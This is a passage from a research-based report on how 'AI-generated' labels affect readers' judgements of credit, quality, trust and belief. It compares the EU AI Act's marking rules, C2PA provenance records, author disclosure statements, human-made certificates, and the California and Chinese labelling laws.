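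*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that artists lose credit even when they keep the final choice of output. Casey makes that choice in both stories.

No exact replication of the 2020 study appears to have been published. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. One of its experiments described an AI called Tony that liked playing the guitar and could "make intentional decisions", so, as in the 2020 study, the description changed both the AI's personality and its abilities. *Boundary crossing* varied humanlike character and creative autonomy separately, unlike the 2020 study, but it asked students about the paintings and about the AI as a painter, not about how much credit a human artist should get.

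### How much help, and from whom

*Can ChatGPT be an author?* (Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, 2024) compared help from an AI with help from a person. Its 602 participants judged a novelist who had received a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel. How much authorship and responsibility they gave the novelist depended on the degree of help, but not on whether it came from a person or an AI. They gave human helpers more credit than AI helpers for the same work. Some of the credit that a novelist loses by using AI therefore seems to go to nobody.

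Arthur Jago and Glenn Carroll's result was even less favourable to the critics. According to UW Tacoma's *Who Made This?*, people gave producers more credit for work done with an AI's help than for work done with identical help from another person. In the other study, the two kinds of help reduced credit equally, so neither study found a greater loss of credit for using AI. Participants apparently judged cases like the essayist's about as the ghostwriter comparison suggests, or a little more generously.

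The kind of AI can also affect how people assign credit and blame. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 participants, repeated in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model had learned from their own earlier writing. This personalisation did not significantly change the blame for harmful texts, except to some extent in China.

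In these experiments, people knew something about what the human and the machine had each done. A bare label leaves that out, and readers seem to assume that the machine did everything. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people distrust headlines labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines are true or human-made. According to the article's title, as cited in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), this is because "they assume full ai automation".

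Together, these findings make the critics' prediction plausible. People give less credit as the amount of help rises, and a bare label leads them to assume the maximum. But Altay and Gilardi studied scepticism about headlines, not credit for journalists. The most direct evidence comes from a study by Rae, which *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises. Readers' trust in the quality of the text did not vary, but they thought creators labelled as using AI were less qualified and had made less effort.

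### Ratings of identical work

The largest set of experiments on quality found a small but persistent penalty for disclosing AI involvement. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. All the experiments used creative writing by ChatGPT, but the researchers varied what participants believed about its source. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, disclosure lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%.

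The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. The abstract of *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* attributes the penalty to lower perceived authenticity. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since, so the size of the penalty today is uncertain.

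*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller experiment, found that author labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment, or on whether people would recommend a story. The 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or given no author line. With only about 85 people in each group, however, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations, so it doesn't contradict the larger study.

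The labels strongly affected how much effort people thought the stories had taken. Participants estimated about 148 minutes on average for a story labelled human-written and far less for the same story labelled AI-written. This is close to the critics' worry, because many readers give credit for effort. But the belief that a story took little time can be correct.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit pictures they like to humans, whatever the real source. Without labels, people therefore also make the opposite mistake, crediting a generated picture they admire to a human painter. The study recorded no purchases, so it doesn't show whether labels would change what people pay. These experiments cover writing and pictures, and their results may not carry over to music.

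### Trust in the person who discloses

People may also think less of someone for using AI, whatever they think of the result. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in the user, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The research involved 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and the drops in trust included 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for a company that used it in advertisements and 20% for a graphic designer (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Participants who often used AI themselves also trusted the discloser less.

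*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss of trust to three judgements: that the person's way of working is less typical, shows less commitment and is less authentic. They mention in a footnote that disclosure also creates doubt about whether good work comes "from the human or the tool". This is almost exactly what the critics fear, but the researchers measured commitment instead of competence, partly because that doubt makes competence hard to interpret. Their results therefore show that trust falls but don't show how people divide the credit.

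Other studies found little or no loss of trust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two trust games with real money, in which people mostly didn't trust a partner less after learning that the partner had written messages with AI. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries, found no distrust of research text disclosed as AI-generated. One possible explanation for the different results is that people expect a designer or professor to do certain work personally, but don't expect that of a stranger in a game. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

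A systematic review of AI in journalism, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, similarly found no uniform penalty. Effects on the credibility of the news itself were mostly absent or depended on the circumstances. Effects on trust were negative or neutral more often than positive, but fewer studies had measured them. The evidence on disclosure penalties is also geographically limited. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that the experiments it cites used only American, Dutch and British participants, so only the Dutch samples came from a country where the AI Act applies.

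### Belief in true and false claims

An AI label carries no information about truth, so it cannot make people doubt only false content, as an ideal label would. *AI labels in practice*, from the Bochum security research centre CASA, explains that a label on an image shows whether AI created it, not whether it is factual. Participants in its first study initially found labels helpful, but that changed when they used them.

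Altay and Gilardi's result suggests that labels reduce belief in true headlines as well as false ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that a label made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), most earlier studies tested labels on text, not images. It describes one experiment on images in which labels reduced belief, but every image was AI-generated and misleading. Such a test can show the benefit of a label but not its harm to honest users, such as a museum that publishes an accurate reconstruction.

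Lower perceived accuracy doesn't always make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw an AI label believed it, yet the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded those who saw no label (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95% CI −1.73 to 1.96). *From AI labels to trust* found that labels on AI-generated videos made the videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share.

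Labels' small effect on persuasion is awkward for both sides. A reader can accept that a machine wrote an argument and still find it convincing, as the essayist who wants to close the main street would hope. But such a label would also do little to protect voters from machine-written propaganda.

### "Generated", "assisted" and "edited"

A label's wording affects what readers conclude, though there is little evidence on the distinctions that writers care about most. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes an early study in which people correctly associated both "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. The Act uses "deepfake" without requiring that intention, so a label with that word could unfairly suggest that a film studio was trying to deceive its audience.

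Milder wording doesn't reliably prevent a penalty. In the 16 experiments on creative writing, ratings also fell when participants believed that someone had written the text with an AI's help. Ober reports that trust still declined when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. But Deep Paper, a site with machine-written summaries of research, describes an experiment in which disclosing AI editing lowered a text's ratings a little and disclosing AI generation lowered them much more. If the summary is accurate, readers distinguish between degrees of help when judging quality, even if any AI use makes them trust the writer less.

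"AI-assisted" could also mean many things. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* includes an experiment with 527 Americans on art that humans and AI made together. It excluded works for which the human only supplied prompts, comparing the prompter to a patron who commissions a painting. The story that a writer steered through forty prompts falls between these two categories, and the experiment doesn't show how readers would divide the credit for it.

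*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared one-line and detailed disclosures in news articles. Only the detailed version reduced trust, though both led more readers to check the sources. About two-thirds of participants nevertheless preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to see the details on request.

In the user tests of the EU icons, an added word such as "modified" helped, but the tests provide little evidence on the objection. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives no sample size or effect size for them and doesn't mention any question about credit. A reader could understand that "AI GENERATED" means a machine produced the picture and still wrongly conclude that nobody planned it.

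### Which effect the law intends

The law's first aim is for people to recognise when AI has generated or altered what they see. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the purpose as reducing the risk of deception. None of the three effects is a direct aim of the law.

Changes in belief come closest to that purpose, but only where AI involvement affects what the content can prove. Someone who sees a label on a lifelike video of a flood should stop treating it as a recording, but need not stop believing that the flood happened, because the video may illustrate it accurately. If labels make people doubt everything AI helped produce, including true reports, they go beyond what the law's purpose requires.

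Lower ratings of quality and less credit for the user are side effects of labelling. The Act neither requires nor forbids readers to enjoy a labelled film less or think less of its director. These side effects can be acceptable if readers have good reasons for reacting this way.

### Bias or reasonable judgement

An obvious reply to the critics is that readers want to know how a work came about and may reasonably value it less once they do, as in Fisher's example of *Emma*. *From AI labels to trust* also argues that lower confidence in artificial content can be appropriate. An experiment in which readers rate identical texts lower when they are labelled as AI-generated therefore doesn't by itself show bias.

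Suppose 90% of the unlabelled headlines on a website are true, but only 80% of those labelled AI-generated. A reader who knows this and cannot check a particular headline should trust the labelled ones slightly less. That includes the labelled headlines that happen to be true, because the reader can't tell which they are. But if the reader believes 90% of the unlabelled headlines and only 60% of the labelled ones, the gap in trust is 30 percentage points, while the gap in accuracy is 10. Distrust of true headlines is a drawback of labelling, but to show that readers are biased, researchers would also need to know how accurate labelled headlines are.

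*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that a label supplies "a category" and no evidence about the particular item. Most experiments can measure the label's effect but can't show whether the discount readers apply to AI-labelled work matches a real difference between AI and human works, because researchers usually vary the label while every item has the same real source, often a human one. A better experiment would vary both the label and the source, with some labels true and others false, and compare the discount with the real difference.

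A second test would give people evidence about the particular work. Readers of the essay about the main street could see the ten drafts and the essayist's criticisms, or a fact-checker's report. If they had marked the essay down only because they assumed carelessness, the penalty should shrink. If it stayed the same, bias would be more likely. The proofreading result is some evidence of bias, since trust fell even when people described a very small role for AI. But participants may reasonably have doubted such a convenient statement, so the test should use evidence that readers can trust.

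Enjoyment is harder to assess because readers of a short story have the whole text in front of them, and a label can't warn them of a hidden factual error in the plot. Someone who enjoys the story less may be prejudiced, or may care whether another person wrote it, and accuracy figures can't prove that preference wrong. Researchers could still look for inconsistency, such as a judge who promises to assess only the prose but gives identical prose a lower mark when it is labelled as AI-generated.

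An experiment with Airbnb profiles suggests that people sometimes use AI labels to draw conclusions about the person behind the work. The profiles were identical and human-written, but the researchers presented some as AI-written. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. If people just disliked AI text, the label should also have lowered trust when every host seemed to use AI. In a mixed group, the label may suggest which hosts took a shortcut. This inference is reasonable if careful hosts usually write their own profiles, but it is unfair to a host who uses AI because of dyslexia.

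### Marks that readers never see

Nearly all these experiments used labels or statements that participants could see. Article 50(2) mostly produces marks that readers never notice, so a 6.2% penalty for visible disclosure cannot be applied to every watermarked story. Readers who see no notice may still guess whether AI wrote the text. In the persuasion experiment, 39% of people without a label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc warned the drafters of the Code that if some content has visible labels, people might also take the absence of a label as a sign of human work.

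Readers may lose the most trust when they learn of AI use from someone who has detected a mark. Ober reports that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use, for example with a detector, than when the person disclosed it. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports a similar difference in an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. Readers who were told at the start that AI had generated the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less information, but the institution kept its credibility. Telling readers afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source.

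These results give the essayist a practical reason to disclose Claude's help before a magazine editor tests the essay. They also support part of the complaint that a watermark takes the choice away from the writer, since a writer who says nothing now risks the larger penalty. Readers' reactions may depend heavily on how the editor reports the result. "May have been processed by Claude" is a much weaker statement than "AI-generated", but these experiments don't show whether readers would treat it as weaker.

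## Disclosures that record the human's part

If readers take a bare "AI-generated" label to mean that a person did almost nothing, one remedy is a fuller disclosure that records who did what. People would have to be able to check it, and it would have to survive copying. It would still have to warn readers who might be deceived, since that is why the law requires disclosure.

The cheapest change is a milder word. Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026) suggests that labels could describe AI-generated content as "altered by AI". That would suit a photograph from which AI removed a tree, though the EU's "AI MODIFIED" icon already covers such a picture. On a picture made from a one-line prompt it would be false, because there was nothing to alter. The other proposals add information instead:

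| Design | Says who did what | Can be checked | Survives copying | Warns of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list of operations | The software's part in detail, the person's part barely | Yes, for steps inside the signing software | Often not | Yes |
| Creator's identity claim | The person's name and claimed role | The name, if a trustworthy issuer backs it; not the role | Often not | Only beside an AI mark |
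| Author's statement | As fully as the author likes | Rarely | Only if someone copies it too | Not if the author lies |
| Human-made certificate | Only that no AI took part | By auditing how the person worked | Rarely | Very little |
| Signature of an accountable person | No | Yes, for the signature | Often not | No |

### A record of each operation

Measure 1.3 of the Code encourages signatories to include more in signed metadata than the mark alone. Bontcheva and colleagues list the time, the names of the system and its provider, and, for content that AI has altered, the type of operation, such as "object removal". IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets the measure as referring to Content Credentials and an extension of it for creators. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, the main standard for signed metadata.

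C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) includes a sample record for a photograph from which AI removed a tree. Put into plain words, it contains:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| First action | Opened an existing picture at 10:00:00 on 1 April 2025 |
| Second action | Edited it at 10:01:30 |
| Software | ExampleGenAI Studio, version 3.1.0 |
| Source type | Existing material combined with AI output |
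| Area changed | A rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels, with its position |
| Description | AI removed a tree from the background |

A viewing program could draw a box around the altered area. In a 12-megapixel photograph the box would cover about 1.3% of the picture, so viewers would see that AI had not made the whole thing. That would have answered the photographers who complained about Instagram's "Made With AI" tag. The record also helps viewers, because a small change can matter a great deal. If two neighbours are in court over whether the tree blocked the light, the case depends on the 1.3% of the picture from which the tree was removed.

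Disclosures record the human's part in much less detail. C2PA has a source type for human edits, so if an illustrator generates an image of a harbour and then repaints the sky by hand, the record can show both steps. But when the illustrator tells the system to move the lighthouse to the left, the software makes the change, so the record would naturally list an AI edit and omit the illustrator's decision.

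Two optional features could help. One is a field for the level of human oversight, but the value in C2PA's example, "prompt_guided", describes a one-line prompt as well as forty careful ones. The other stores the prompts, reference images and settings in the record as inputs, which would show the ten rounds of criticism behind the essay about the main street if the essay were in a suitable file. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal or sensitive information, and says software should obtain the writer's consent before embedding them. Jason Allen would presumably have refused, since he would not disclose his Midjourney prompts in a lawsuit whose outcome might have depended on them.

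Even a validly signed record covers only what happened inside the software that made it. Someone could generate a picture elsewhere, strip its metadata, then open it in an editor and retouch it by hand. The new record would accurately list human edits to a picture of unknown origin, and a hurried viewer might think a person made the whole picture.

Social networks often strip metadata, so a copied picture can still lose its record. C2PA also allows the record to be stored outside the picture, for instance online, but anyone checking a stripped copy then needs something else, such as a watermark, to find the record.

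### The complaint that detail is only encouraged

In *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, published in Tech Policy Press the day after the duties took effect, Santos and Castellanos (2026) call the optional status of Measure 1.3 the main gap in the Code's rules for providers. They point out that the Code requires only a "binary AI generated marking". They make the same criticism of visible labels, since the Code only encourages an explanation of what AI changed, and add that labels easily get lost as people edit and re-share content.

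Bruna Santos and Jacobo Castellanos work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that took part in drafting the Code, and Castellanos co-chairs a C2PA task force. They are therefore recommending an approach they helped build. They are concerned about viewers who cannot tell what AI changed. They don't mention credit for artists, but a photographer who resents a bare AI label would want much the same reform.

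WITNESS (2026) wants provenance to be mandatory in the next version of the Code, which the Commission has promised to review at least every two years. The case is good for pictures, video and sound, because editing software could often record its own changes with little extra work. Mandatory provenance would do less for a person who contributed by giving instructions. More detail may not win readers' trust either, since only the detailed disclosure reduced trust in the experiment with news articles.

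WITNESS also defends a "right to remain unverified", which matters to people who film abuses and cannot safely attach their names to the footage. A mandatory list of operations is compatible with that right as long as it doesn't have to name the people who ordered them.

### Adding the creator

C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* says that since version 2.0 the standard has focused on "machine" identity, meaning the application, service or device that signs the record. This is close to what the critics describe, since the record identifies the tool but not the user. For people and organisations, C2PA recommends specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

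With CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a creator can prove control of a digital identity and document their role in making a file. The photographer could sign as the person who took the picture, next to the software's entry about the tree. The Code allows for this, because Bontcheva and colleagues advise providers to keep user-requested details separate from the AI mark.

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions*, a large organisation such as a newspaper can sign with its own certificate, while an individual can use an intermediary that collects and verifies evidence of their identity. The initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that a valid signature shows only that whoever controls an identifier signed the claim. It also warns that anyone can create one type of identifier. The initiative's software therefore treats every issuer that is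 not on an approved list as untrusted.

Even if a disclosure gives a verified name, the role it states may be false. Someone who typed "harbour at dusk" could give their real name and falsely claim to have planned the composition. Attaching a name to the claim might still deter some liars.

### Why plain text cannot carry the record

Unlike a PDF or Word file, plain text such as a chat reply has no separate place for metadata. A record can travel with it only as characters in the text, either hidden or visible.

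C2PA has tried hiding the record in the text as invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as two versions of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one of them. A record of 2,000 bytes becomes roughly 2,000 invisible characters at the end of the text. Encypher, which maintains the software and sells related services, says in its *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* that these characters persist through copying and pasting. They do if someone copies the whole essay, but not if a reader quotes only the second paragraph.

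Unicode's maintainers object to the method. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) says it uses valid characters in a way the standard does not permit. Two months later, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposed that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters, which would put a long row of boxes at the end of the essay. Its reason was that attackers can use invisible text to deceive readers or slip instructions to an AI system.

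*Content Binding* (2026), an individual's IETF draft, not an adopted standard, suggests a visible signed block below the text instead. The block is more honest but just as easy to delete.

The statistical watermark survives partial copying better because it runs through the wording, but it can't hold a history of ten drafts. It could carry a short reference number for an online record. Somebody would then have to store the essayist's prompts, and any long enough quotation from the essay could lead back to those prompts.

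### Statements by the author

Many academic journals and universities instead require authors to state which AI system they used and what for. This fits the view that disclosure is the writer's to make, as Luke Topfer argued about his columns.

A good disclosure statement can record far more than any metadata. In *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, Cable lists the ten steps behind a post for the University of Kent. Cable drafted it by hand in a notebook, photographed the pages and had ChatGPT transcribe them without changing a word. ChatGPT then suggested copy-edits, which Cable approved or refused one at a time, and looked for weak points in the argument. Cable occasionally accepted a clearer sentence from ChatGPT, and a colleague read the post before the last edits. ChatGPT's log would include the photographed notes, but not the drafting by hand or the colleague's comments.

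The weakness is that readers have to take the author's word for it. Cable includes a picture of the handwritten notes, but few writers will do that for every article, and a dishonest one can omit the statement or invent the notes. Journals can punish a false statement by retracting the paper, but the reader of a blog post has no such remedy.

Marks and statements are more useful together than separately. If an author says that AI only corrected the spelling and a detector finds a strong watermark throughout, the statement is almost certainly false. If the author says that AI translated the text from Polish, an editor would expect the same watermark and can ask the author to support that explanation with drafts. This comparison doesn't help when the author used a system that leaves no mark.

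### Certificates for human-made work

Some creators label only human-made work. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* cites publishers that obtain a "Books by People" label and filmmakers who put an "AI-free" notice in the opening credits. It compares these labels to the controlled designation of origin on French wine, which supports a higher price.

Checking such a claim properly requires examining the creative process. The blog points out that copyright law applies to the finished work and has no procedure for this, and that an audit would need fixed rules about what human creativity is. Drafts and notes help, but a novelist can copy out an AI draft by hand. Deliberate imperfections prove nothing, since anyone can add them. The burden of proving this falls on people who didn't use AI, and it will be heavier for a self-published author than for a large publisher.

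On the misattribution argument, certification makes the problem worse, because the essayist who worked through ten drafts with Claude cannot have the certificate and falls into the same uncertified group as someone who typed one line. Certification also does little to protect readers from deception. As long as most honest writers have no certificate, readers can infer almost nothing from its absence.

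### Verifying the person instead of the machine

*Article 50 Needs a Verifiable "Who"* (2026), a post on the Commission's discussion site Futurium by the developers of a product called RealStamp, argues that watermarks show whether a machine made something but not whether "an accountable human" stands behind it. It proposes that a person sign the content with a secret key locked in their own phone or computer, and that a public log record the signature. Work made with AI would be "entirely valid" as long as someone signed it.

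This removes the insult, because the only name on the essay is the essayist's. It also resembles the exception in Article 50(4) for text that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for. But it doesn't record who did what, and the developers don't intend it to, so an editor, a ghostwriter's client and a novelist would all sign the same way.

Rémy Wehrung, a cryptographer, welcomed the idea in a comment but pointed out that a bot could have produced the signature. He suggested requiring a physical gesture, such as a fingerprint. But the gesture would prove only that someone touched the device, so the owner of the sailing website could approve the agent's article every morning without reading it. Wehrung also asked what happens to a person's earlier publications if someone steals the device.

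Loss of anonymity is the more serious drawback. A whistleblower has good reason to publish without a verified name. Wehrung suggests a cryptographic proof that would show that an accountable person signed but not reveal who. An institution would probably still have to check the person's identity first, and a government could pressure that institution.

The signature also could not replace a label on a deepfake. If an identifiable person signed a lifelike video of a flood that never happened, viewers would know whom to hold liable, but they might still believe the video.

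### California and China

The other two large disclosure regimes, California's and China's, are in force. California's applies in stages, and only the duties on makers of generative AI have begun. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives their start date as 2 August, the same day as Article 50. In a statement published by Senator Josh Becker's office (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules said that California's law had helped them negotiate those rules. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard on the form of the labels.

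| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video and audio | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Whom it obliges | Providers with over a million monthly visitors or users; large platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028 | Providers, platforms, app stores and users who post AI content |
| Visible label | The provider must offer it as an option | The provider must add it if the output could confuse the public |
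| Wording | Must identify the content as "AI-generated content" | Must combine "AI" with "generated" or "synthesised" |
| Hidden record | Names the provider and the system, with the time | Names the provider and gives the content a reference number |

Neither law's wording avoids the objection, and California's is blunter than the EU's. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) prescribes the same visible disclosure for any content that a system "created or altered", so the photograph with its tree removed would be labelled "AI-generated content". The hidden records in both places include the name of the company that supplied the tool but not what the user did.

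California's law avoids much of the objection because of its scope. It doesn't cover text, so essayists are unaffected, and users decide whether a picture gets the visible label. The law may eventually help photographers too. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires new cameras from 2028 to offer the option of including a hidden disclosure in the pictures they take. A photographer who turned it on could show that a picture was originally taken with a camera and that AI was used later.

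China's rules are stricter than the EU's in that people who post AI content must declare it themselves, with no general exemption for private use like the one in the AI Act. But they also give users more say, because a user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may supply one once the user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and must keep a log of who received it for at least six months. The essayist in Shanghai could therefore be the first to tell readers about the AI's help, and could explain the ten drafts in the same sentence, but would still have to disclose it.
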